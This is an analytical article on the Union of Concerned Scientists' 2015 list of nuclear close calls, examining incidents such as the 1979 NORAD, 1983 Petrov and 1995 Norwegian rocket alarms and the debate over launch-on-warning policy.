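# The Union of Concerned Scientists' List of Nuclear Close Calls and False Alarms

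## The 2015 list and the warning systems it describes

A nuclear close call is an incident that raised the risk of a nuclear launch or explosion but caused neither. In 2015 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a six-page fact sheet of such incidents. The document is dated April 2015, but the group's web page for it is dated January 15.

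The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that combines technical analysis with campaigning. David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, physicists who co-directed its Global Security Program, wrote about missile alert and false warnings for UCS, but the fact sheet has no named author.

UCS drew up the list to support a demand that the United States take its missiles off "hair-trigger alert," which the military prefers to call "high alert" or "ready alert." Crews staff the missiles around the clock and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* (2014), can launch them in as few as ten minutes. This readiness allows launch on warning, a decision to fire after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. The US government calls this "launch under attack," but in accounts of Soviet practice that phrase means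 firing after the first detonations, while the attack continues.

The argument for firing so early is that missiles in silos cannot move out of the way. A Soviet or Russian land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, estimated that a president facing a credible warning would have perhaps 10 minutes of that time to decide. Unlike a bomber, a missile cannot turn back after launch, and it has no mechanism for destroying itself in flight.

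### How a warning travels

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the clearest public account of the American system. Hart and Goldwater, both senators, had investigated a run of false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. A warning began with satellites, which detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Coastal radars would then detect a submarine-launched missile (SLBM) within minutes, and northern radars would detect a land-based intercontinental missile (ICBM) several minutes after that. Because satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, something that causes a false detection in one should not cause one in the other. The designers relied on this as their main check on doubtful data.

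Four command posts received the results: NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, in Nebraska; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and coastal radars sent data directly to all four. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analyzed it and passed on its conclusions. A duty officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's account of a submarine attack against the sensor data, but had only NORAD's conclusions about what the northern radars detected.

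Any sign of a threat, even an ambiguous one, led to a conference call, and there were three levels:

- **Missile Display Conference.** Duty officers at the four posts compared their data. The call ended when NORAD's commander judged whether North America faced a threat.
- **Threat Assessment Conference.** If the commander thought a threat possible, this call brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order first steps to help forces survive an attack.
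- **Missile Attack Conference.** This call added the president. As of October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

SAC could also act without waiting for a conference. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, concluded from the declassified accounts that SAC's duty controller had the discretion to send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines.

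Calls at the lowest level were common. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine calls in 1979, plus 78 about a possible threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 alone, there were 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats. (Podvig gives 1,500 to 2,000 a year, which fits 1979 but is well below the 1980 rate.) There were so many calls because the satellites were designed to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also reported many other things in the atmosphere and on the ground whose heat resembles a rocket's. Some routine calls only recorded a change in how operators had positioned a sensor.

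Very few of these incidents were escalated. The senators found 147 possibly threatening detections in eighteen months, but only four Threat Assessment Conferences. The people monitoring the screens routinely saw false indications, so the number of display conferences is a poor measure of how close anyone came to a launch.

### The thirteen entries

UCS grouped its examples by cause. The table uses the same groups and gives UCS's account of each incident, including some details that other records contradict.

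| UCS's grouping | Date | Country | What went wrong | What ended it | Kind of incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous data | January 25, 1995 | Russia | Norwegian research rocket looked like a US submarine missile | Satellites showed no further launches | False alarm |
| Ambiguous data | March 15, 1980 | United States | One of four Soviet training missiles seemed to be heading for the US | UCS does not say | False alarm |
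| Natural phenomena | September 26, 1983 | Soviet Union | Sunlight on clouds looked to a satellite like five missile launches | Duty officer reported a false alarm | False alarm |
| Natural phenomena | October 5, 1960 | United States | Radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for missiles | Doubts, because the Soviet leader was in New York | False alarm |
| Human error | November 9, 1979 | United States | Simulated attack appeared on live screens | Satellites did not confirm it | False alarm |
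| Human error | October 28, 1962 | United States | Test tape and a real satellite confused radar operators | No explosion at the predicted time | False alarm |
| Fault in the warning system | June 3 and 6, 1980 | United States | Computer chip failed | Warning systems showed no further signs of attack | False alarm |
| Other technical fault | October 23, 2010 | United States | Launch center in Wyoming lost contact with 50 ICBMs | Contact returned after nearly an hour | Loss of control over weapons |
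| Other technical fault | November 24, 1961 | United States | One switch failed and cut SAC off from NORAD and the Greenland radar | A bomber overhead reached the radar station | Alert caused by silence |
| Other technical fault | January 24, 1961 | United States | Bomber lost a wing over North Carolina and two nuclear bombs fell | One of six safety devices on one bomb still worked | Weapons accident |
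| Procedures not followed | August 29–30, 2007 | United States | Crew at Minot, North Dakota, loaded six nuclear cruise missiles by mistake | Maintenance crew in Louisiana noticed | Handling lapse |
| Procedures not followed | 2003 | United States | Half the Air Force's nuclear units failed safety inspections | Nothing to stop | Handling lapse |
| Other human error | August 1974 | United States | President Nixon was depressed, unstable and drinking heavily | Defense secretary had emergency orders routed through him | Doubt about the president's fitness |

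Seven of the thirteen entries are false alarms in the strict sense that a warning system or its operators reported an attack that was not happening. The November 1961 alert nearly fits this definition, but no sensor reported anything; officers inferred a possible attack from dead telephone lines. The other five concern the custody and command of weapons. They belong on a list of close calls but are not evidence about how warning systems fail.

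The false alarms also differ from one another. In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected four real missiles, and the officers on the warning call had to decide what the launches meant. For each missile, the warning system calculated a "threat fan," the area where it might land given its direction and path, and one of the four fans reached North America. Odom (1980), a White House military aide, wrote the same day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that this fan took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. He called launches from the area where the missiles were fired "not unusual."

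### Three alarms before the satellites

In the early 1960s, officers could not yet check satellite data against radar. The first operational warning satellite reached orbit in 1971, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. In the three earliest alarms on the list, officers had to find another reason to doubt the warning.

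The moonrise alarm of October 5, 1960, came from a radar station at Thule, Greenland, that had entered limited service only days earlier. Thule was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the chain of northern radars. A contractor still operated it, the equipment still needed final calibration, and the site had no tracking radar to follow a single object. Echoes from the rising moon set off alarm level five, then the highest, in NORAD's operations center. The radar scanned the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. The declassified Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that something crossed the lower fan and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one, which is far too slow for a missile whose whole flight lasts half an hour.

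Accounts of the reaction disagree, as Wright acknowledged in his write-up for UCS. He reported that the radar gave a certainty of 99.9 percent, and that some versions have officers calmly checking the system while others describe a "sense of panic." Accounts also differ on the size of the supposed attack. The fact sheet describes dozens of missiles, while a 1962 newspaper report described only one. A television re-creation reviewed in Time's *Television Actuals* depicted more than a hundred objects, with officers considering advising Washington to retaliate.

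The official histories are more consistent about why nobody acted. The computers predicted no points of impact, and Wainstein and colleagues add that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Even the television version mentioned the lack of impact points. This detail is specific and appears in separate accounts, although military historians had some interest in making their service look calm. It explains the inaction better than the reason UCS chose, which was that Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. UCS also wrote that NORAD "went to its maximum alert level," which suggests an order to forces. The Air Force history records only the alarm level that the moon set off.

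Engineers soon found a way to keep lunar echoes out of the computer. The later record supports Wright's larger point that the designers had never considered the problem and learned of it only by running the system. Air Defense Command's historians write that signal generators used for maintenance and vehicles driving near the radar reflectors caused further false reports. They then describe a series of alarms from satellites and debris crossing both radar fans, at Thule and at a second station in Alaska, which continued until a modification in July 1961 stopped them.

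The alarm of November 24, 1961 began without any warning data. The first public account, Fryklund's (1962) *4-Minute Nightmare* report for the Washington Star, describes a signal board at SAC headquarters near Omaha showing at 5 a.m. that something had gone wrong with the northern radars. Destroying them would have been a logical first move in an attack. Officers tried to call Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, picked up the red telephone that connected him to every SAC base and ordered all bombers on alert to taxi to the runways.

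Both a Soviet attack and a communications breakdown looked unlikely. The Berlin crisis was then at its height, but intelligence showed no Soviet preparations, and analysts believed the Soviets had too few weapons to do more than damage the United States and bring on their own destruction. A breakdown seemed improbable to Power's staff because the communication lines had backups, which they assumed would fail independently. In fact, the backup lines all met at one point. If two independent lines each fail one day in a thousand, both will be down on the same day about once in a million days, but if they share a switch, both go down whenever the switch does. UCS adds that AT&T had assured the government that separate circuits existed.

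The accounts differ on how the alarm ended. In Fryklund's version, the lines came back after a little more than four minutes. UCS, following a later book, says it ended when a bomber circling over Thule made contact with the station. In both accounts, no aircraft took off. Power let the bombers keep moving to the runways as a precaution, and twelve and a half minutes after his first order, half of SAC's bomber force stood ready. Fryklund relied on officials who were proud of that figure and anxious to show that no accidental war had been possible, so his reassurances warrant some skepticism. But he was right that even if Power had launched the bombers, they would have turned around unless they received a further order to proceed.

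The third alarm occurred on October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The northern radars could not detect missiles from Cuba, so warning had to come from elsewhere. Just before 9:00 a.m., operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that an attack was under way and that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have covered the same area were not operating. A separate facility should have told Moorestown to expect the satellite, but it had been given other work because of the crisis.

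NORAD alerted its whole command. Then 9:02 passed, and news came that nothing had exploded. This is the most troubling of the three early cases, because nobody diagnosed the error in time and the alarm ended only when the predicted explosion did not happen. Besides fraying nerves, the crisis had weakened the safeguards by taking away the facility that would have identified the satellite.

### Where the list came from

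UCS took its examples from published work. Seven of the thirteen entries cite *Command and Control* (2013), a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser. The Moorestown entry relies on *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by the political scientist Scott Sagan, and both 1980 entries rely on a congressional audit, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The remaining three draw on press reports, an earlier list of accidents and two declassified government documents.

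The list is also a selection, as UCS itself wrote. It omits an incident from October 3, 1979, when a radar on the Oregon coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, although the GAO audit lists it on the same page as the 1980 incidents. Colonel William Odom, the same White House aide, received a call about it at four in the morning. He found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to documents released with the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The list also omits a seven-minute Threat Assessment Conference on June 21, 1978, which Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, traced to a computer mistake at a single radar. Because that radar came so late in the warning sequence, he thought from the start that an attack was very unlikely.

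UCS later turned the fact sheet's stories into an online "roulette wheel," which Drollette (2016) introduced to readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *Nuclear Roulette*. The Future of Life Institute also built on the fact sheet, and its *Nuclear Close Calls* timeline lists UCS and Schlosser among its main sources. An incident that appears on several such lists may therefore come from a single book.

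UCS was more careful than many who have drawn on its list. It wrote that several things must go wrong before a weapon launches or explodes by mistake, that only one or two did in most past incidents, and that many of these incidents therefore posed no serious risk in themselves. Moorestown is one of the exceptions, because a tape, a satellite, missing radars and a missing notice coincided there. UCS worried that failures happen routinely and that each one removes a layer of protection.

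UCS also cautioned that only a few Soviet and Russian incidents have become public, and it presumed that a list similar to the American one exists. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which keeps its own list, has "no doubt" that there were as many incidents on the Soviet side. Neither group offers evidence for the number. Eleven of UCS's thirteen entries are American and two are Soviet or Russian, but this ratio depends heavily on which government opened its files, so it cannot show whose systems failed more often.

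## The alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 and what later evidence changed

The best-known entries on the list are a simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979, a Soviet satellite alarm in 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Declassified memos and cables survive from the weeks after the 1979 alarm. The main challenge to UCS on the other two comes from Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, who has had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semiofficial histories.

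### November 9, 1979

The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in 2015 that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a working NORAD computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. It said that within minutes missile crews went on their highest alert, bombers prepared for takeoff, and the plane from which the president could direct a nuclear war took off without him. After six minutes satellites had not confirmed an attack, and officials decided they did not need to act.

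Pentagon officials told reporters that a training tape had caused the 1979 alarm. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's commentary on declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. GAO's auditors likewise blamed test data that had entered the live warning computers. Those computers were part of an upgrade that was running five years late, and NORAD had no separate system for testing software. It had requested one before the alarm but didn't get the money. Afterward it got a $16 million test center away from its mountain headquarters.

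A NORAD review board spent four months investigating and could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD's commander told the Air Force chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger 1980). A tape may well have played a part, since American diplomats told NATO allies that part of a test tape had been sent out by mistake. But UCS was still saying in 2016 that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, which the investigators never established.

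NORAD ran attack simulations on the same computers that would have had to report a real attack, and its officials had already recognized the problem. Training technicians to pick the right tape would not have fixed it. Sagan, whose book UCS used for other entries, complained that defense officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than their own organization.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a top-secret memo. Odom passed it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers in Colorado could not tell at first that the attack was a simulation, because it looked like a mass raid with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. But SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, and within sixty seconds officers there noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack could not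 have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. A Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

In 2015, UCS credited the satellites with ending the alarm, but its longer 2016 report, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, credited the radars. Brown credited both, and the designers meant the system to rely on both.

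Accounts agree that ten fighters and the airborne command post took off, but they differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* gave NATO allies the same assurance. But *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews were on heightened alert.

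Brown's memo deserves more weight than the cable, which officials wrote to reassure allies and which gave a false reason for the fighters' takeoff. But Brown was defending his department, and one piece of evidence supports UCS. Hart and Goldwater reported that until the false alarms of June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert bomber crews on any indication of attack. If those instructions already applied in November 1979, crews probably did go to their planes. The claim about missile crews is weaker, and UCS itself softened it in 2016, writing only that they were "notified".

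Within a week, Brezhnev (1979) protested in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, calling the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger." He also objected that, according to reports, nobody had informed Carter or the defense secretary. Senator Hart later raised the same point with NORAD, whose briefers answered that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the protest as the start of a propaganda campaign meant to exploit Carter's attitude toward nuclear weapons. He warned that the campaign could harm NATO's decisions on new missiles in Europe, due the next month, and wanted a sharp reply. The United States replied sharply in December, calling the message "inaccurate and unacceptable."

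Marshall Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet affairs, thought this unwise. In a 1979 internal State Department memo, he asked whether Americans would not worry if they learned of a similar alert in the Soviet Union. He added that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and described a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me." UCS printed this remark prominently. The remark is genuine, but Shulman was an adviser on diplomacy, not on warning systems, and it is unclear whether the memo reached the secretary. Brown drew the opposite conclusion from the same six minutes and told Carter that they offered "considerable reassurance." He had good evidence that the cross-check worked that morning, but one success was not enough to dismiss Shulman's worry that officials were getting used to false alerts.

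The most famous story about this alarm may describe events on another date. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom reported that other warning systems had detected nothing.

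The National Security Archive dated this call to November 9, 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits that date. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dated it to June 3, 1980. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and in a document the National Security Archive later published, Odom described monitoring the night's conference call as "eerie." The figure of 2,200 also fits June, when a faulty chip put 2s where zeros belonged, but the figure of 250 does not. Odom's own 4 a.m. call in October 1979 could have added to the confusion. UCS left the story out of its entry, so the uncertain date does not affect it.

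### September 26, 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, the computer for the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. Within a few minutes it reported several more, enough for the system to classify them as a missile attack. The satellites had been in full service for only nine months. The crew checked the equipment and programs that night and found no malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had produced a signal that the software mistook for the bright plumes of rising missiles, which the satellites were designed to detect. A commission of inquiry reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

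Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had evidence besides the computer's warning. Operators could also look at the picture from the satellites' sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not start a war with so few missiles. He knew the system was new and had raised false alarms before. He reported to his superiors that the alarm was false, although he could not yet be sure.

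UCS described the rules Petrov broke in two ways. In its entry for the incident, UCS said procedure required him to report an incoming attack. In the introduction to the same fact sheet, it made the much larger claim that procedure called for him to recommend launching Soviet missiles. Wright (2015), in *Stanislav Petrov And The Day the World Almost Ended (Really)*, went further, calling Petrov a launch officer who "literally saved the world" by refusing to do his job of starting a retaliatory launch.

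In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) argued that this misplaces Petrov in the chain of command. He had made a similar case in 2022 on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. Petrov's center operated satellites and had no authority over missiles. Its computer sent the alarm upward automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, so Petrov could not have held it back and could only add his own judgment. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff were above his center, and each could assess the alarm for itself.

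If all of them had believed the September 1983 alarm, according to Podvig, the duty officer at the General Staff would have used a secure network to call together the country's leaders, probably including the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could have used their briefcase terminals to send a preliminary command enabling the Soviet launch system, which in peacetime was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for proof of an attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Only after that could the leaders have ordered a launch, and they could still have decided against one. There would have been no explosions, because no missiles were in the air.

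Wright assumes that the Soviet Union kept its missiles ready to fire before American warheads landed. Podvig found that Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it in favor of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. They did so partly because the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had too little time to decide once radar confirmed an attack. Planners also expected enough weapons to survive for a retaliatory strike. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

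This posture was changing by 1983. The Soviet Union had begun to prepare for "launch under attack", which in Soviet usage still meant launching only after actual detonations. It hardened its forces so that a missile could launch even after warheads had hit nearby silos.

Podvig's account rests on limited evidence. He describes the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as "virtually nonexistent." For the launch procedure he relies heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet missile forces, and he acknowledges that there is no reliable information about exactly who had to join the leaders' call. One semiofficial history even dates the satellite alarm to July. Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the warning, but outsiders have seen so few Soviet records that this is weak evidence that it didn't. In 2022 he called it certain that someone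 above Petrov would have recognized the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called it only likely.

Frightened leaders might also depart from procedure. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on sensor data alone, although he thinks the leadership would have considered it extremely risky. Even a preliminary command would have been serious, because it would have removed the main peacetime barrier to a launch and given a reserve command post authority to order one if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The command would have come in the same month that Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people.

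Even with these doubts, the balance of evidence is against UCS's stronger version. Nothing in Podvig's account suggests that Petrov would have recommended a launch, and the claim that he "saved the world" depends on a posture that the Soviet Union probably did not have. Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise, because the satellites' designers were proud that computers made the assessment and it took courage to tell superiors that the computer was wrong. Petrov did not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm, and Podvig admits that nobody else knows either.

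### What Soviet commanders did with other alarms

Other Soviet false alarms that did reach the top provide a partial check on this account. The clearest example is not on UCS's list. On January 13, 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show off the system, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

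In March 1979 the Soviet system made a similar mistake with the path of an American missile, which operators were using for calibration. According to Podvig, neither alarm started the launch procedure. UCS's account of the NORAD alarm fits the 1978 incident better than it fits the NORAD alarm, because in 1978 an identifiable person did feed training data into a live system.

Soviet officers had little faith in their equipment. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile force command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as a mistake. These stories come from the same kinds of books as the rest of Podvig's evidence, so they are not fully independent of it. But they do suggest that a false alarm could reach the General Staff without bringing the country near a launch, as Podvig thinks happened in 1983. The same skepticism might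 also have led officers to ignore a real order.

### January 25, 1995

UCS wrote that a Russian radar misidentified a Norwegian research rocket as a missile from an American submarine and Russian nuclear forces went on full alert. President Boris Yeltsin then activated his nuclear briefcase and retrieved launch codes, "preparing for a retaliatory launch." The alarm ended when satellites watching American missile fields showed no further launches.

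The rocket, a Black Brant XII, caused confusion because it was much larger than anything Norway had launched from the site before and climbed toward the North Pole to about 1,500 kilometers, in view of a warning radar on Russia's Kola Peninsula. UCS added in 2016 that the upper stages matched the speed and altitude of an American Trident missile, and that the rocket's position would have suited an attempt to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

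What happened in Moscow is much less clear. A Russian news agency, citing a defense ministry source, reported that missile defenses had shot the rocket down. Russia had no such defenses in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day Yeltsin announced that he had used his briefcase terminal to confer with military leaders. UCS's claim about retrieving codes to prepare for a launch therefore has some basis, but it goes well beyond what Yeltsin announced.

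Podvig doubts that the conference even took place. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on January 25, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the following day. That evidence is a private message sent to Podvig in 2014 by Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command systems. It is not enough to settle the matter, but Yeltsin is the only source for the claim it challenges. If he did use the briefcase, he could at most have joined in sending a preliminary command under the standard procedure, and there is no account of him doing so.

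The Union of Concerned Scientists also seems to have lost confidence in the story. Its 2016 report left out the briefcase, without explanation, but kept the claim that Russia put its forces on full alert. Podvig's reconstruction includes no such alert. Without the briefcase and the alert, the story is that a real radar alarm reached some command center in Moscow, at a time when relations were good enough for officers to doubt it.

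### The protection that did not depend on the warning

Podvig concluded that "perhaps the most important factor" in containing Soviet false alarms was the decision not to rely on launch on warning. He also credited the widespread belief that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis and the operators' distrust of their equipment, both of which helped Petrov. A rule against firing before warheads explode works even when everyone in the chain of command believes a false alarm. But that belief about how war would start gives no protection once there is a crisis, and operators may learn to trust better equipment.

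The 1983 alarm therefore looks less dangerous than UCS presented it, but for a reason that supports UCS's call for the United States to give up the option of firing on warning. By Podvig's account, the Soviet Union did not rely on that option during years of unreliable sensors and repeated false alarms. Critics who cite Podvig to play down Petrov's role have to accept this point too, since it rests on the same evidence. They can fairly reply that the American alarm of 1979 ended safely under a different posture because officers compared data from independent sensors. The Soviet record also doesn't guarantee how Russia would act today, since its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable warning of a missile attack since 2020.

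## The case against launch on warning and the replies to it

The Union of Concerned Scientists made its fullest case against launch on warning in January 2016. The close calls support only part of it. The rest concerns how much time a president would have, what submarines could do after an attack, and whether the option to fire early deters anyone.

### The time available

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), American sensors would detect a Russian land-based missile within the first three minutes of its 30-minute flight, and the staff monitoring them would have another three or four minutes to judge whether the warning was genuine. Senior officers would then confer and brief the president for no more than a minute. The president would have at most 12 minutes to decide, and probably much less. UCS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Taking Nuclear Weapons Off Hair-Trigger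 Alert* says a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, so detection and assessment alone might use up half the flight.

Warning staff have not always kept to this schedule. In two past false alarms, they reportedly took eight minutes to interpret confusing data and lost their posts as a result. UCS took this from a 2015 report by the disarmament group Global Zero and did not identify the alarms. If the extra minutes came out of the president's time, the president would have seven or eight minutes instead of 12. Dismissing staff for slowness would also give their successors a reason to put speed ahead of accuracy.

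General Lee Butler, the last commander of SAC, said the system was "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack." William Odom, who had reported several false alarms to the White House, told an interviewer in 1999 that firing hundreds of warheads after a few minutes' thought was "an absurd way to go to war." Both men knew the procedures well, but neither could know how a president would respond to a convincing warning.

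UCS argued that warning systems are so complex that false alarms will recur, often in forms nobody predicted. Officers may not be able to identify a false alarm within a few minutes, especially in a crisis, when they are more likely to believe it. Nobody can recall a missile fired by mistake. Because submarines hidden at sea could retaliate after an attack had landed, UCS concluded that the option to fire earlier increases the danger and does not strengthen deterrence.

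The incidents are relevant to the first two steps of the argument. They leave little doubt that false alarms recur. There is less evidence that a few minutes may be too little time to recognize one. The best evidence for this is the 1962 Moorestown alarm, which lasted past the predicted time of impact.

Wright argued that American submarines would still deter Russia even if an attack destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles. About 1,050 warheads would remain on the submarines, and he found it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. The 1,050 figure is a little high because some submarines are always in port. UCS's own estimates imply about 900 warheads at sea, which is still ample for his argument.

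The U.S. government largely agrees about the submarines. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the United States can launch under attack but "does not rely on" doing so for a credible response, because its forces can withstand a first strike. The remaining dispute is whether the option adds enough to justify its risk.

UCS goes slightly too far in answering that launch on warning adds nothing to deterrence. It argued that a rational Russia would be deterred either way and an irrational one would not be deterred at all, but a rational leadership could wrongly believe that it can find the US submarines or cut off their orders. Being able to launch silo-based missiles before they are hit gives some protection against that mistake. The protection is probably small, since a 2012 Pentagon study that UCS cited found that Russia could not gain a significant military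 advantage, mainly because the submarines would survive.

### Turning the switch

UCS wanted the United States to remove launch on warning from its war plans and to take its land-based missiles off alert by "safing" them.

Every Minuteman III silo has a safety switch, which maintenance workers turn when they enter. This opens a circuit, so a launch command cannot ignite the first-stage motor, but the launch crew, several miles away, can still monitor the missile. To make the missile ready again, someone must travel to the silo and turn the switch back. President George H.W. Bush used this method in 1991 when he ordered 450 older Minuteman II missiles off alert, and maintenance crews needed no more than two days to do it. Estimates for restoring today's whole force to alert range from about half a day to several days.

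Safing would also stop an intruder from firing a missile by sending a false command through the thousands of miles of cable that link launch centers to silos. But it would not affect submarine missiles, which UCS would leave ready to launch within 15 minutes. A president could still fire those on a false warning, so changing the war plans matters more than safing.

Other governments would struggle to verify either change. Removing the warheads, or placing a barrier over each silo, would be easier to observe and slower to undo. UCS saw safing as a first step that the United States could take alone, with verification to follow in a later agreement.

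### From incidents to probabilities

UCS argued that the more incidents occur, the greater the chance that one will end in disaster. If each serious false alarm has probability p of leading to a launch, the chance that n such alarms all end safely is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one launch is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one serious alarm a year for 50 years. If each alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch, the chance of a launch over the period is about 5 percent. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is about 39 percent. We could not tell from 50 safe years which figure was right, because a safe record is likely in both cases.

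A short safe record proves even less. UCS's list contains seven false alarms in the strict sense. If each had carried a 35 percent chance of a launch, all seven would still have ended safely about one time in twenty. The details of the alarms, rather than the number that ended safely, give good reason to think the real chance was far lower.

The formula assumes that alarms are independent, that p never changes and that nobody learns, none of which is quite true. NORAD moved its software testing away from its live computers after 1979, which should have lowered the risk. A crisis raises the risk and can also cause the errors, as at Moorestown. If 49 alarms in calm times each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a launch, and one alarm in a crisis had a 1 in 20 chance, the total risk would be about 5 percent, nearly all of it from the crisis alarm. UCS's claim is therefore true of dangerous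 incidents, but a rise in routine ones may add very little risk.

UCS cited the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, to show why official confidence deserves suspicion. NASA's managers had put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers had put it closer to 1 in 100. The program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, a program still has about a 61 percent chance of completing its first 50 flights safely, so early success could not have proved the engineers wrong.

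The comparison is a fair warning about institutions that judge their own safety, but it doesn't give a probability of nuclear war. Nobody can test how often a president would believe a false warning in the way that engineers test how often a part fails.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate the risk of such a war. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to combine to cause one: a false alarm, its escalation to a conference with the president, and a decision to launch. They took alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983 and treated one US-Russian crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

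"Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and ..." (2013) gives a median estimate of 0.9 percent for the chance each year that either country would launch on a false warning, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If the risk stayed constant for 50 years, the ends of that range would mean a 1 percent and a 97 percent chance of war. About half of the average risk came from crises, although the model's inputs put the two countries in crisis well under 1 percent of the time.

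The estimate is so uncertain partly because no leader has ever launched on a false warning. To estimate the probability of a launch decision, Barrett and colleagues first treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then lowered the estimate for each case that had ended safely. Under such a rule, seven safe cases still leave an average estimate of 1 in 9. High values in the model therefore reflect a shortage of data more than evidence that leaders came close to firing. The model also assumes that Russian procedures resemble American ones and that both countries might fire on warning, which conflicts with Podvig's account of Soviet practice. Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

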